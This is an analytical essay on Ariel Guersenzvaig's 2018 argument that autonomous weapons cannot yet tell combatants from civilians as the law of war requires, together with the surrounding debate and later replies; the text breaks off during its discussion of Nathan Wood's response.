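# Ariel Guersenzvaig's 2018 argument that autonomous weapons fail the principle of discrimination

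## The law of war and the debate over autonomous weapons before 2018

Ariel Guersenzvaig is a design and technology ethicist and a professor at Elisava, a school of design and engineering in Barcelona. In March 2018 he published *Autonomous weapon systems* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. He argued that these weapons should be banned before armies use them widely, because machines at the time could not tell soldiers from civilians as the ethics and law of war require.

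### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". This definition comes from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense and is the most common one, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. Guersenzvaig uses nearly the same words. People still build an AWS and decide to send it out, but no one looks at a particular target and decides to fire on it.

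Piloted drones such as the Predator and Reaper, which the United States flew over Afghanistan, could find and follow a target while their crews sat on the other side of the world, but a human made the decision to shoot. *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it fires without any human involvement. The report also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter, which is a real possibility because the operators of some systems that shoot down incoming rockets have about half a second to overrule the computer.

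It is unclear exactly which weapons count as autonomous. Human Rights Watch said in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Soon afterwards, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said that they did, citing anti-tank mines, some loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find something to hit) and the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles. This disagreement is partly about what "autonomous" means. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, calls a machine "automatic" if it runs through a fixed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, and "autonomous" if it adjusts to what its sensors report in an open setting. By these definitions, a gun that shoots at fast objects heading for a ship is close to automatic. The argument about civilians matters most for weapons that would seek out and attack people on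 land.

### The rules on conduct in war

Just war theory is the philosophical tradition on when people may fight a war and how they may fight it. Its rules on conduct, called jus in bello, apply to both sides whatever the justice of their cause. In the traditional version there are three main principles:

- Discrimination: fighters must tell lawful targets from protected people and objects, and attack only the former.
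- Proportionality: the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
- Military necessity: they may use force only so far as defeating the enemy requires it.

These principles still allow an attacker to strike a military target while foreseeing that civilians will die as a side effect, so long as the attacker does not aim at them and the number of deaths is not excessive.

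International humanitarian law (IHL) turns the principles into treaties and customary rules. Lawyers generally call the first principle "distinction" and philosophers call it "discrimination". Wood (2025) notes that some analysts think the two words refer to separate legal requirements. This doesn't affect Guersenzvaig's argument, because he treats IHL as just war theory put into practice. The lawyers' rule and the philosophers' principle are therefore the same requirement in his argument.

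The modern text of that requirement is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States never joined the Protocol, but states generally accept the rule as customary law that binds everyone.

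Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, such as firing blindly into a town; those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one; and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article also contains the proportionality rule and the provision that makes discrimination so hard in practice, which is that civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A villager who fires at a patrol is a lawful target while he is doing it, but he is a civilian again once he has stopped taking part, even though he looks the same.

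Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. These duties depend on somebody checking the target. If a weapon picks its own target an hour after launch, either its commander must have ruled out civilians beforehand or the weapon must check the target itself.

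Two more articles specify who may not be attacked. Article 41 protects anyone hors de combat, or out of the fight because of capture, surrender, wounds or sickness, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also covers anyone the attacker should have recognized as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.

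An attacker cannot always tell combatants from civilians by their clothing. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack, but the Protocol recognizes that in some conflicts they cannot, and it lets them keep their combatant status if they carry their arms openly during the engagement and while deploying for it. An attacker therefore has to judge what people are doing and what they are about to do.

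These rules can make a weapon unlawful per se, meaning however anyone uses it, or make only certain uses of it unlawful. A biological weapon is the usual example of the first kind. An army could release it on a barracks, which is a lawful target, but the infected soldiers would pass the disease on to civilians and nobody could stop it. An assault rifle is an example of the second, since a soldier can use it lawfully against an enemy position or unlawfully against prisoners. AWSs would be easier to ban under existing principles if they were unlawful per se. The natural basis for such a ban is the clause in Article 51 about weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Supporters of this argument say that nobody can properly aim an AWS if it cannot tell a military objective from anything else. Opponents of a ban say that an AWS is like the rifle, and the lawyers Michael Schmitt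 and J.S. Thurnher would support this view with the example of tanks in an empty desert.

### Arkin's proposal

The debate that Guersenzvaig joined began with Arkin's proposal that engineers could build robots that obey the laws of war, and that such robots might eventually obey them better than soldiers do. Arkin, who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army, made this proposal in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems*, and a 2010 article.

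Arkin's design centred on software he called an "ethical governor", which checks the robot's decision to fire before the gun can be used. Human Rights Watch describes how it would work. The governor first checks a proposed attack against a list of yes-or-no constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, including that the target must be a combatant. A single violation blocks the attack. If there is none, the attack still goes ahead only if the robot's orders require it. The governor then assesses proportionality by assigning numbers to factors such as the chance of a militarily effective strike and the likely damage to civilians and their property, and combining them with sensor data. It permits fire only if the attack satisfies every constraint and keeps collateral damage to a minimum relative to the military necessity of the target.

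Arkin added a mechanism that he named "guilt". The robot keeps a number, Vguilt, which goes up whenever it registers an ethical violation. When Vguilt passes a threshold, Maxguilt, the robot can no longer take any lethal action.

Arkin based his case for building these systems on how badly people behave in war. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a restatement of his position from 2013 or later, lists revenge, poor training, weak leadership and the pleasure of killing among the causes of war crimes, and argues that a significant number of soldiers cannot strictly obey the law. In his view, a robot can wait when identification is uncertain because it has no life to protect. It could also use sensors that people lack, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit what one already expects, which he cites as a likely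 cause of the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

He wanted robots to do better than human soldiers, a much lower standard than perfection. Even so, he expected them to reach it "not soon and not easily", and he listed target discrimination and the recognition of people hors de combat among the unsolved problems. His group's prototype had run only in simulation. He thought robots would first be suitable for narrow situations in wars between states, rather than for the counterinsurgencies that Western armies were then fighting.

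### Sharkey's three objections

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey answered Arkin and called for a ban. Guersenzvaig later based his argument on this paper, particularly on Sharkey's claim that robots lack three components needed to comply with the principle of discrimination.

The first is adequate sensing. Robots have sensors such as cameras, infrared, sonar and lasers. These may show that something is a human being, but Sharkey thought they could show little more, and certainly not whether the person was an insurgent, a bystander or a wounded man trying to surrender. In 2012, laboratory systems could recognize still faces, but Sharkey doubted that they would be of much use on moving people seen from the air. He pointed out that British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up. His example of how weak machine discrimination then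 was is the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a database of friendly ones, and dives onto the radar if it finds no match. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey's second objection is that a computer carries out procedures that someone has written down in full, and nobody can write down a definition of "civilian" in this way. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines civilians only by what they are not. The objection depends heavily on how the system is programmed. A system that learns from labelled examples needs no written definition, but somebody still has to label the examples, and a picture often doesn't show whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

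The third is an understanding of what the whole situation means, beyond identifying the objects in it. Sharkey calls this battlefield awareness or common sense reasoning, and Guersenzvaig calls it contextual awareness. A machine that could see perfectly and identify every uniform would still lack it, so better cameras do less to answer this objection than the others.

Sharkey was firm that the robots of 2012 could not discriminate, but he was more careful about the future. He expected limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. He suspected, without offering proof, that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", and conceded in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his mind. He based his case for acting at once on his claim about existing machines and on the view that nobody should risk civilian lives in the hope of a breakthrough.

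Sharkey's reply to the ethical governor is, to my mind, the best part of the paper.

Sharkey objected to the design itself. The governor has no sensors and cannot tell a combatant from a non-combatant. It relies on other systems to make that distinction, which nobody had built in 2012, and then applies the rule. If those systems classify a civilian as a combatant, a constraint against shooting civilians will not prevent the robot from firing. Sharkey also objected to the vocabulary. He wrote that the "guilt" function works like a thermostat, and that a plain name such as "weapons disabler" would have misled fewer lawyers and generals.

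He also raised two objections that Guersenzvaig's argument does not depend on. First, software can help choose a bomb that kills fifty schoolchildren instead of two hundred, but it cannot decide whether the target was worth any such attack, which is the hard part of proportionality. Second, when a robot kills the wrong people, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or someone else should be held responsible.

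### The campaign for a ban

Human Rights Watch brought these arguments to a wider public a few months later. Its report adds the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier would probably understand the scene and hold fire, but a robot might register two armed individuals and a third person running towards it.

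The example also shows a limit to Arkin's point that a robot can take the risk of waiting. Article 50 calls for waiting in case of doubt, and a robot should be good at this because it has no fear of death. But it will wait only if it registers doubt, so a robot that mistakes the toys for rifles with high confidence will not wait.

Human Rights Watch drew a stronger conclusion than the example supports. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would inherently lack the human qualities needed for discrimination, because judging a person's intentions requires understanding their emotions, and only a being with emotions can do that. It cited the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that a system without emotions could not predict other people's emotions from its own states. They may well be right, but such a system might predict emotions in some other way,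 such as from a great deal of observed behaviour. If Human Rights Watch's argument were sound, it would rule out lawful AWSs forever, but Guersenzvaig's argument is about current machines and does not depend on it.

The report recommended that states adopt a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Sharkey had already pointed to the example of the coalitions of non-governmental organizations that pushed through the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention against cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China did not join these treaties, but Sharkey wrote that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since.

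According to Human Rights Watch, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began pressing states to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. In April of that year Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the matter in his annual report to the Human Rights Council. Righetti (2018) treats this as the moment when autonomous weapons became an international issue.

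Arkin thought a ban premature and probably unenforceable. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had itself once called the use of precision-guided weapons in cities a moral imperative because they spare civilians. If robots might one day spare more civilians, he saw no sense in forbidding the technology before anyone had done the research. But he supported a moratorium on deployment until the weapons could meet international standards. He and his critics were therefore closer than they sounded on what armies should do with the machines they had. They disagreed about whether to prevent the research and who should bear the burden of proof.

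Many AI researchers joined the campaign in 2015 by signing an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. By Guersenzvaig's count, about 1,500 researchers in AI and robotics signed it at first. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which they described as a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. By then, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and others were also working on objections based on respect for persons, which would apply even to a machine that never mistook its target.

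The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons before opening formal talks in 2017.

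## The 2018 article, step by step

### Which machines he meant

Guersenzvaig sets aside the piloted Reaper drone and the Terminator, which represents any robot soldier about as intelligent as a human or more so. He writes about the weapons in between, which would choose their own targets and which engineers could plausibly build within a few years.

The most intelligent machine Guersenzvaig considers is one that excels in a single domain, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He also includes self-driving cars, though he thought they still needed a lot of work. An autonomous weapon's domain would be war, which he considers far more complex than Go or city traffic.

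According to Guersenzvaig, many experts thought that armies could already field a robot that hunts and kills enemy fighters by itself, or would be able to within years. He accepts this. The danger is that such a robot is much easier to build than one that can also identify whom to spare, and armies have reasons not to wait for the second kind. Autonomous weapons cost less than crewed ones and put fewer soldiers at risk, and military authorities in the United States and the Netherlands had already spoken well of them.

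Guersenzvaig's main opponents, Schmitt and Thurnher, predicted in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that autonomous weapons would have general artificial intelligence with human-like cognitive abilities, although they granted that nobody agreed on when it would arrive. Guersenzvaig was discussing a different kind of machine, so some of the disagreement is about which machines each side means.

Guersenzvaig says IHL interests him because it is closely related to just war theory, and he treats it as a guide to what is ethically permissible. Finding a gap in the treaties would not refute his ethical argument, since a weapon they don't prohibit could still kill people whom the theory protects. But he concludes that the weapons would be illegal as well as unethical, so he also has to address lawyers' objections.

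### The argument in five steps

The article is in continuous prose, but its main argument comes to this:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the attacker discriminates between combatants and non-combatants.
2. AWSs built with current technology would probably fail to do so.
3. Using them now would therefore violate IHL and be ethically impermissible.
4. Deploying them now would not keep harm to non-combatants as low as possible, and the possible harm is serious enough to justify acting early.
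5. States should therefore ban AWSs pre-emptively, or at least suspend their use.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the first step. The second is a factual claim, and most of the exchanges below are about it. Guersenzvaig bases it on Sharkey's objections about sensors, the definition of a civilian and contextual awareness. Some supporters of autonomous weapons had accepted it too. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist writing for the think tank IEET, wrote that the more responsible of them recognized that existing computers could not discriminate well enough.

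The fourth step draws on rule utilitarianism and a precautionary approach. A rule-utilitarian judges an act by whether it follows the rule whose general adoption would have the best results. One mission in which an AWS harmed no civilians would therefore prove little, because a rule-utilitarian would ask how many civilians would die if armies in general were free to use the weapons. A precautionary approach restricts something that may cause serious harm before anyone has settled how dangerous it is.

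Guersenzvaig states the factual premise more strongly early in the article, where AWSs are "currently technically incapable" of complying with IHL, than in the conclusion, where they "would likely fail to discriminate". If the weapons are incapable, the third step follows directly. If they would only probably fail, the step also needs the premise that nobody should risk civilian lives at those odds, which a precautionary approach supplies.

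### Tanks in an empty desert

Schmitt and Thurnher think critics of AWSs confuse whether a weapon is unlawful per se with whether someone has used it unlawfully. Their example is the SCUD missiles that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missiles were inaccurate, and Iraq used them indiscriminately, which was unlawful. But the missiles themselves were lawful, because an army could also have fired them at troops in open desert, or at a very large base, without seriously endangering civilians.

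They apply the same reasoning to an AWS that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. If a commander sends it against a tank formation in a remote desert with no civilians, its inability to recognize them endangers nobody, though sending it along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic may well be unlawful. A weapon with even one realistic lawful use is not unlawful per se, so if the desert case is sound, Sharkey's legal basis for a ban fails.

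Guersenzvaig answers that autonomous weapons will not stay in the desert. They are becoming more mobile, and he regards the ability to roam in search of targets as their intrinsic characteristic. Fighting also moves from place to place. He concludes that it is "nonsensical" to speak of a battlespace known beforehand to be totally safe, so there is nowhere a commander could allow the weapon not to discriminate.

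This reply is too strong. The definition of an AWS requires that it choose its own targets, but not that it choose where to go. A gun bolted to a post on a border would count as one if it picked its own targets. A weapon that moves can still have a boundary in its software, a time limit and a list of permitted target types. In the article Guersenzvaig was answering, Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no country was contemplating weapons that would hunt without such limits, and that for the foreseeable future AWSs would operate within an area set by humans. He could reasonably have doubted this prediction about what states would do, but he would have needed to argue that they would abandon the limits, which doesn't follow from the weapons' ability to roam.

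A weaker version of his reply is sound. A commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. A valley that was empty at noon may have refugees in it by evening, and the original check becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches and the more ground it covers. This counts against a weapon that loiters for a day over farmland, but hardly at all against one that searches ten square kilometres of open sea for twenty minutes. So it supports limits on how long and how widely an AWS may search, but not a ban.

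Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, had already conceded much of this, although he too favours a ban. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in restricted domains than critics have admitted. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians. In air combat, or in attacks on enemy artillery and air defences, military equipment is fairly easy to tell from civilian equipment, and tanks have distinctive outlines and heat and radar signatures. In his view, target identification systems could already make these distinctions reliably, and an AWS might do better than a person in such settings. He concludes that the weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate". The paper, which Guersenzvaig cites for its argument about respect, counts against Guersenzvaig's own claim about roaming.

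Sparrow also identifies a more serious problem for the desert case than roaming. Discrimination is much easier in a desert with no civilians, but a weapon must still avoid attacking enemy soldiers who are hors de combat. A tank crew may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight, and their tank will look much as it did before. Sparrow gives the example of a warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It is no longer a threat, but its radar and infrared profile may not have changed. He mentions "surrender beacons" that would signal a machine to hold fire, but these would not help a soldier who fell unconscious before he could switch one on.

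### Number plates, uniforms and a sausage pizza

Schmitt and Thurnher also pointed to how good military sensors had become. In a passage Guersenzvaig quotes, they say modern sensors can assess an object's shape, size and speed and identify its type of propulsion. He compares this with a traffic camera, which can detect a speeding car, read its number plate and have a fine sent to the owner. The camera detects things that are well defined. A seven on a number plate is a seven because of its shape, and a ballistic missile has a characteristic shape too. But whether a man without a uniform is a civilian or a fighter depends on what he is doing and why, rather than on his shape.

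The camera comparison is fair as far as it goes, but it concerns only people out of uniform. Guersenzvaig sees this and makes a concession. Software could already tell a uniformed soldier from a civilian in a photograph, he writes, and his evidence is a demonstration that Facebook published in November 2016, in which a program correctly labelled a woman and two policemen. He accepts that engineers might therefore overcome the objections about sensors and definitions where combatants wear uniforms. (The example is a slightly unlucky one. Police officers are normally civilians under IHL, so a weapon that fired at anyone in uniform would have shot two protected people.)

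He then predicts that this concession would soon matter little, because the enemy would stop wearing uniforms once an army fielded weapons that identified soldiers by them. An important sign that separates soldiers from civilians would disappear, and civilians would be in more danger than before, even if the weapons had discriminated well at first. This argument suits a rule-utilitarian because it is about the effects of a practice after everyone has adapted to it.

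Guersenzvaig offers no evidence that combatants would stop wearing uniforms, beyond saying that it takes no leap of faith to imagine. Regular armies have kept their uniforms even though human soldiers also shoot at people wearing them. Soldiers need uniforms to recognize their own side, and those captured after fighting disguised as civilians risk losing the protections of a prisoner of war. The prediction is most plausible if taking off the uniform fools a machine much more often than it fools a person. That may have been true in 2018, but it repeats the claim about contextual awareness, so the uniform argument is not fully independent of that claim. The argument is more convincing for guerrillas, who have less to lose by changing clothes, than for the army of a large state. It doesn't apply to tanks, which can hide or use decoys but cannot easily pass for lorries.

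Guersenzvaig uses a sausage pizza as an example of missing context. He takes it from Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, who wrote in 2016 about the limits of the software Facebook used to describe photographs to visually impaired people. The software could find and label the objects in a picture, with some mistakes, but it could not understand the picture as a whole. A person can easily tell from a photograph of a sausage pizza whether it is vegetarian, but the software could not, because nothing in the image shows that sausages are made of meat. Schroepfer thought computers would need "a model by which they can understand the world", and his researchers were trying to supply one.

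Questions on a battlefield can take many more missing facts to answer than the pizza question, which takes one. Even if a weapon's cameras correctly identify a man with an assault rifle, the rifle does not show that he is a combatant, because, as Sparrow points out, men in many places at war carry weapons as a matter of honour. Retired tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. A soldier lying still may be wounded, or he may be waiting in ambush. People often, though not always, get these cases right because they know how others tend to behave and what is going on around them.

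The pizza example is reasonable but indirect evidence about machines in 2018, because it concerns consumer software and Guersenzvaig has to assume that military systems were no better at understanding scenes. That was probably a safe assumption, given Facebook's resources and researchers. The example is much weaker as evidence about the future, and it could not have shown that machines would never achieve contextual awareness. Schroepfer presented the problem as one that his engineers were working on, and image models now routinely answer questions of this kind.

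### What he leaves aside

Guersenzvaig holds that discrimination is necessary but not sufficient for permissible killing. The combatant must also be a real threat, for example, or the killing must bring a proportionate strategic advantage. So if an AWS discriminated better than human soldiers, his main argument would no longer apply to it, but he could still object.

For lack of space, he does not discuss who answers for a machine's mistakes, and refers readers to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) notes that an AWS might sink a cruise ship or bring down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law. A tort is a wrong for which a court can make someone pay even if no crime was committed. Crootof proposes an equivalent for war, a category of serious violations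 of IHL for which the state itself is responsible. Guersenzvaig calls this a promising avenue. Her views fit awkwardly with his, though, because she thought that a successful ban was unlikely and might even do harm.

He also mentions, but does not develop, an objection from the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow that would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. They argue that nobody should give an unsupervised machine the authority to kill, because a machine cannot have a relation of respect with the person it kills.

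Sparrow builds his version on an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever we do to another person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject", even in war. A soldier may kill an enemy, but must acknowledge him as a person and attack him because of something about him that makes him liable to attack. When an AWS selects the target, it seems that nobody has decided that this particular person should die, so the relation Nagel requires is missing even if the machine aims accurately.

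Sparrow sees a difficulty with this, which is that the AWS may be only a tool, and the relation that matters may be between its victims and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know whom the weapon will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If respect is possible with those weapons, it is hard to see why it should be impossible with an AWS.

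Sparrow therefore falls back on convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people generally take it to mean. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which he interprets as a widespread sense that killing someone by robot treats them like vermin. He admits that this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics would prefer, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. The objection could also fade if people became used to such weapons, since it depends on convention.

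### A ban or a moratorium

None of the five steps depends on the claim that machines will never discriminate. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller divide much of the legal debate into "techno-pessimists", who insist that autonomous weapons will never comply with international humanitarian law, and "techno-optimists", who expect that they will and that war may become less violent as a result. Guersenzvaig's main argument requires neither view. He repeats Sharkey's suspicion that battlefield awareness may be computationally intractable, but his conclusion is about "today's technology" and would stand even if that suspicion were wrong.

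Sparrow finds it difficult to imagine a computer weighing military advantage against civilian deaths, or recognizing who is hors de combat, without human-level general intelligence. Guersenzvaig excluded machines of that kind at the outset, so if Sparrow is right, his argument does not cover the machines that could make these judgments.

This makes the last step, from impermissible use to a ban, the weakest in the argument. A premise about today's machines can justify forbidding them now, but not once they have improved. Guersenzvaig seems to recognize this, because he concludes by asking for a ban "or at least a moratorium" on use, which would protect civilians while researchers and governments discussed the deeper questions. His argument supports a moratorium much better than a permanent ban. Even Arkin had accepted a moratorium on deployment.

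Guersenzvaig's choice of ethical theory makes the problem worse. He reasons as a rule utilitarian, and if the right rule is the one that leads to the fewest civilian deaths, a rule that permits AWSs once they have passed a demanding test might well be better than a permanent ban. If machines came to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, even after the enemy had adapted, his reasoning would favour using them. Sparrow can resist this conclusion because he doubts that a lower death toll is the right standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Guersenzvaig could borrow that answer, or the argument from respect, but he would then be defending the ban on different grounds.

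Guersenzvaig could have made the practical case for a ban in more detail. Under a moratorium, somebody has to decide when the machines are good enough, and the armies that want them would probably run the tests. Once the weapons are in service, their owners will be reluctant to give them up. These are good reasons to make a prohibition hard to lift, and they fit a precautionary approach. But they depend on how states behave, and nearly all of the article's evidence is about what machines can recognize.

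That evidence also bears on how much a ban should cover. The number plates, the uniforms and the pizza all illustrate how hard it is to judge people, so they count against weapons that would select human targets where civilians live. They have little relevance to a weapon that hunts submarines. Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), later argued that the principle limits when and where armies may use AWSs but cannot support a blanket prohibition. Guersenzvaig's premises give no good reason to reject that conclusion for a weapon confined to a small area of open sea for a short time.

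## Replies to the argument and how the article has been cited

### Who cites the article

Douer and Meyer (2018) cite Guersenzvaig's article in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, as one of eleven works, when they mention the calls to restrict or ban autonomous weapons. They cite it in passing, without supporting or disputing his argument.

The two engineers, who work at Tel Aviv University, asked instead how much of an outcome a person causes when a machine does part of the work. Let Y be the machine's classification of a target, and X the operator's choice whether to fire. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the operator's choice is, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain it remains once we know the machine's classification. The operator's share of causal responsibility is H(X|Y)/H(X). It is zero if the operator always does what the machine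 recommends, and one if the choice is independent of the machine's classification.

Douer and Meyer prove that if the operator and the machine place the same values on right and wrong decisions, the share that a rational operator contributes falls towards zero as the machine becomes much better than the operator at telling targets apart. On the usual scale of detection ability, a machine that scores 3 and an operator who scores 1 can together reach at most √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, so the operator adds very little.

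This result is more relevant to Guersenzvaig's argument than the citation is. He objects to weapons that fire without a human decision. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would not solve the problem if the operator sees only the machine's output, because the operator would have no independent way to notice that the machine had misidentified a civilian as a fighter.

Some works on Guersenzvaig's exact question do not mention him. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer discuss whether the principle of discrimination is a good basis for a ban without citing his article. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists authors who object that machines miss the cues separating civilians from combatants, including Sharkey, Sparrow and Human Rights Watch, but not Guersenzvaig. He took his main technical objections from Sharkey, so critics can respond to Sharkey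 directly. The replies below therefore address the kind of argument he made, not necessarily his article.

### Waiting for better machines

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, agree with Guersenzvaig that the machines of the time could not tell valid targets from invalid ones, and they call this the most significant obstacle to autonomous weapons. But they expect future weapons to overcome it, perhaps soon, and they oppose a blanket ban. They think machines that follow the laws of war could become the only ethical way to fight, because machines don't get tired or angry.

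Their proposal is closer to Guersenzvaig's than it sounds. They want moratoria on some types of autonomous weapon while research on other types continues, and they would allow armies to use only "ethical" ones, meaning those that follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A machine that cannot discriminate fails this test, so they would keep the same machines out of war as he would. The disagreement is about whether to encourage work on better ones.

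Some of their evidence that machines would fight more ethically is about aim. They say that computerized weapons already engage targets far more accurately than people can, and that fatigue makes soldiers shoot worse. But hitting a target is a different skill from choosing the right one, and a machine that mistakes farmers for fighters will keep doing so even if it never tires.

### Dignity as the basis for a ban

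Rosert and Sauer, who study arms control in Hamburg and Munich, also accept Guersenzvaig's factual premise. They argue that civilian status depends so much on context and value judgements that software cannot capture it, whether engineers write the rules or train the system on examples. Their objection goes further than Sharkey's objection about definitions, which applied mainly to written rules.

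Even so, Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners not to rely on the discrimination argument. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines succeeded by presenting them as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and later campaigners said the same of cluster bombs, whose unexploded parts go on killing people after a war. Rosert and Sauer think it unlikely but possible that autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, will get better at making this distinction, and they complain that opponents of a ban keep using the possibility to draw campaigners into hypothetical debates about technology. They also worry that a campaign about civilians will lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas. Such a campaign also suggests that autonomous weapons may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are unharmed, which they reject.

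They would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so when it kills someone, soldier or civilian, it reduces that person to a data point. They answer the objection that the victim is dead either way by arguing that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society in which no soldier bears the burden of killing may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. They expect the appeal to dignity to persuade the public too, citing polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI.

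The point about society is the more persuasive of their answers, because it doesn't depend on whether a dying soldier knows or cares what fired at him. But the difficulty Sparrow raised with cruise missiles remains. Dignity also has little to do with weapons that attack equipment, since a missile that picks out an unmanned radar doesn't reduce anyone to a data point. The dignity argument is a much stronger case than Guersenzvaig's main argument for permanently banning weapons that hunt people, but it doesn't support a ban on every AWS.

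Rosert and Sauer's objection undermines only the inference from autonomous weapons' current failures to a lasting ban. It does not show that Guersenzvaig's argument is unsound, because the argument can hold for as long as those failures continue.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) argues that critics apply a double standard. Philosophers expect self-driving cars to make roads safer, although a car in a city also has to interpret confusing scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, drivers breaking the rules, or pedestrians in unexpected places. He doubts that this is easier than telling a civilian from a uniformed soldier. He says engineers could also make the weapons safer with transponders, several kinds of sensor, and limits on where and when they operate. He admits that this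 is speculation, and that only experience will show whether either technology saves lives.

Guersenzvaig points out that war is far more complex than traffic, but the tasks also differ. A self-driving car should avoid hitting anyone, so it rarely has to identify who a pedestrian is, and it can usually brake when the situation is unclear, whereas an autonomous weapon that attacks people has to select which of them to kill.

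Dombrovszki notes in a footnote that people in a war try to deceive autonomous weapons, but replies that everyone in a war has an interest in a clear difference between combatants and civilians. Guerrillas who hide among civilians have no such interest, and Dombrovszki himself lists guerrillas out of uniform as a hard case for these weapons. He also says that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarized zones and so would probably not endanger civilians, which Guersenzvaig denied.

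The charge of inconsistency may still be fair against someone who would ban autonomous weapons for errors they would forgive in a car. But it doesn't show that the weapons can discriminate, and a critic could become consistent by being stricter about cars.

### Wood's reply: the law judges attacks

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, raises the more fundamental objection that it is a mistake to ask whether a weapon can comply with the principle of discrimination. Rifles and bombs do not discriminate, and the law places its duties on the people who use them. A commander must therefore ask what a particular AWS does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its mistakes are likely to harm civilians where the commander wants to use it.

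Wood challenges the inference from "the machine cannot discriminate" to "using it is illegal". Wood accepts that somebody must discriminate, but says the commander can do it when choosing where to send the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher's desert case depends on the same idea, but Wood extends it to places with civilians.

Wood also thinks that critics have the wrong weapons in mind. Most AWSs in use or development attack equipment, and they can recognize a tank largely by matching its shape or signature. Some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by sound or ground vibrations and may confuse a tank with construction machinery. Wood thinks such mistakes make some uses unlawful, but not the weapon itself. He adds that even a use that puts civilian vehicles at risk could be lawful if destroying the tanks were important enough and no weapon that discriminates better were available.

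Weapons that attack people are the harder case, and he divides it into parts. Where soldiers wear uniforms, a machine has to match clothing, which he says machines can already do. In support, he cites Elliot Winter's 2020 article on whether autonomous weapons are compatible with the principle of distinction. He also lists Winter among those who object that machines miss subtle cues. Guersenzvaig held both positions, which are compatible.

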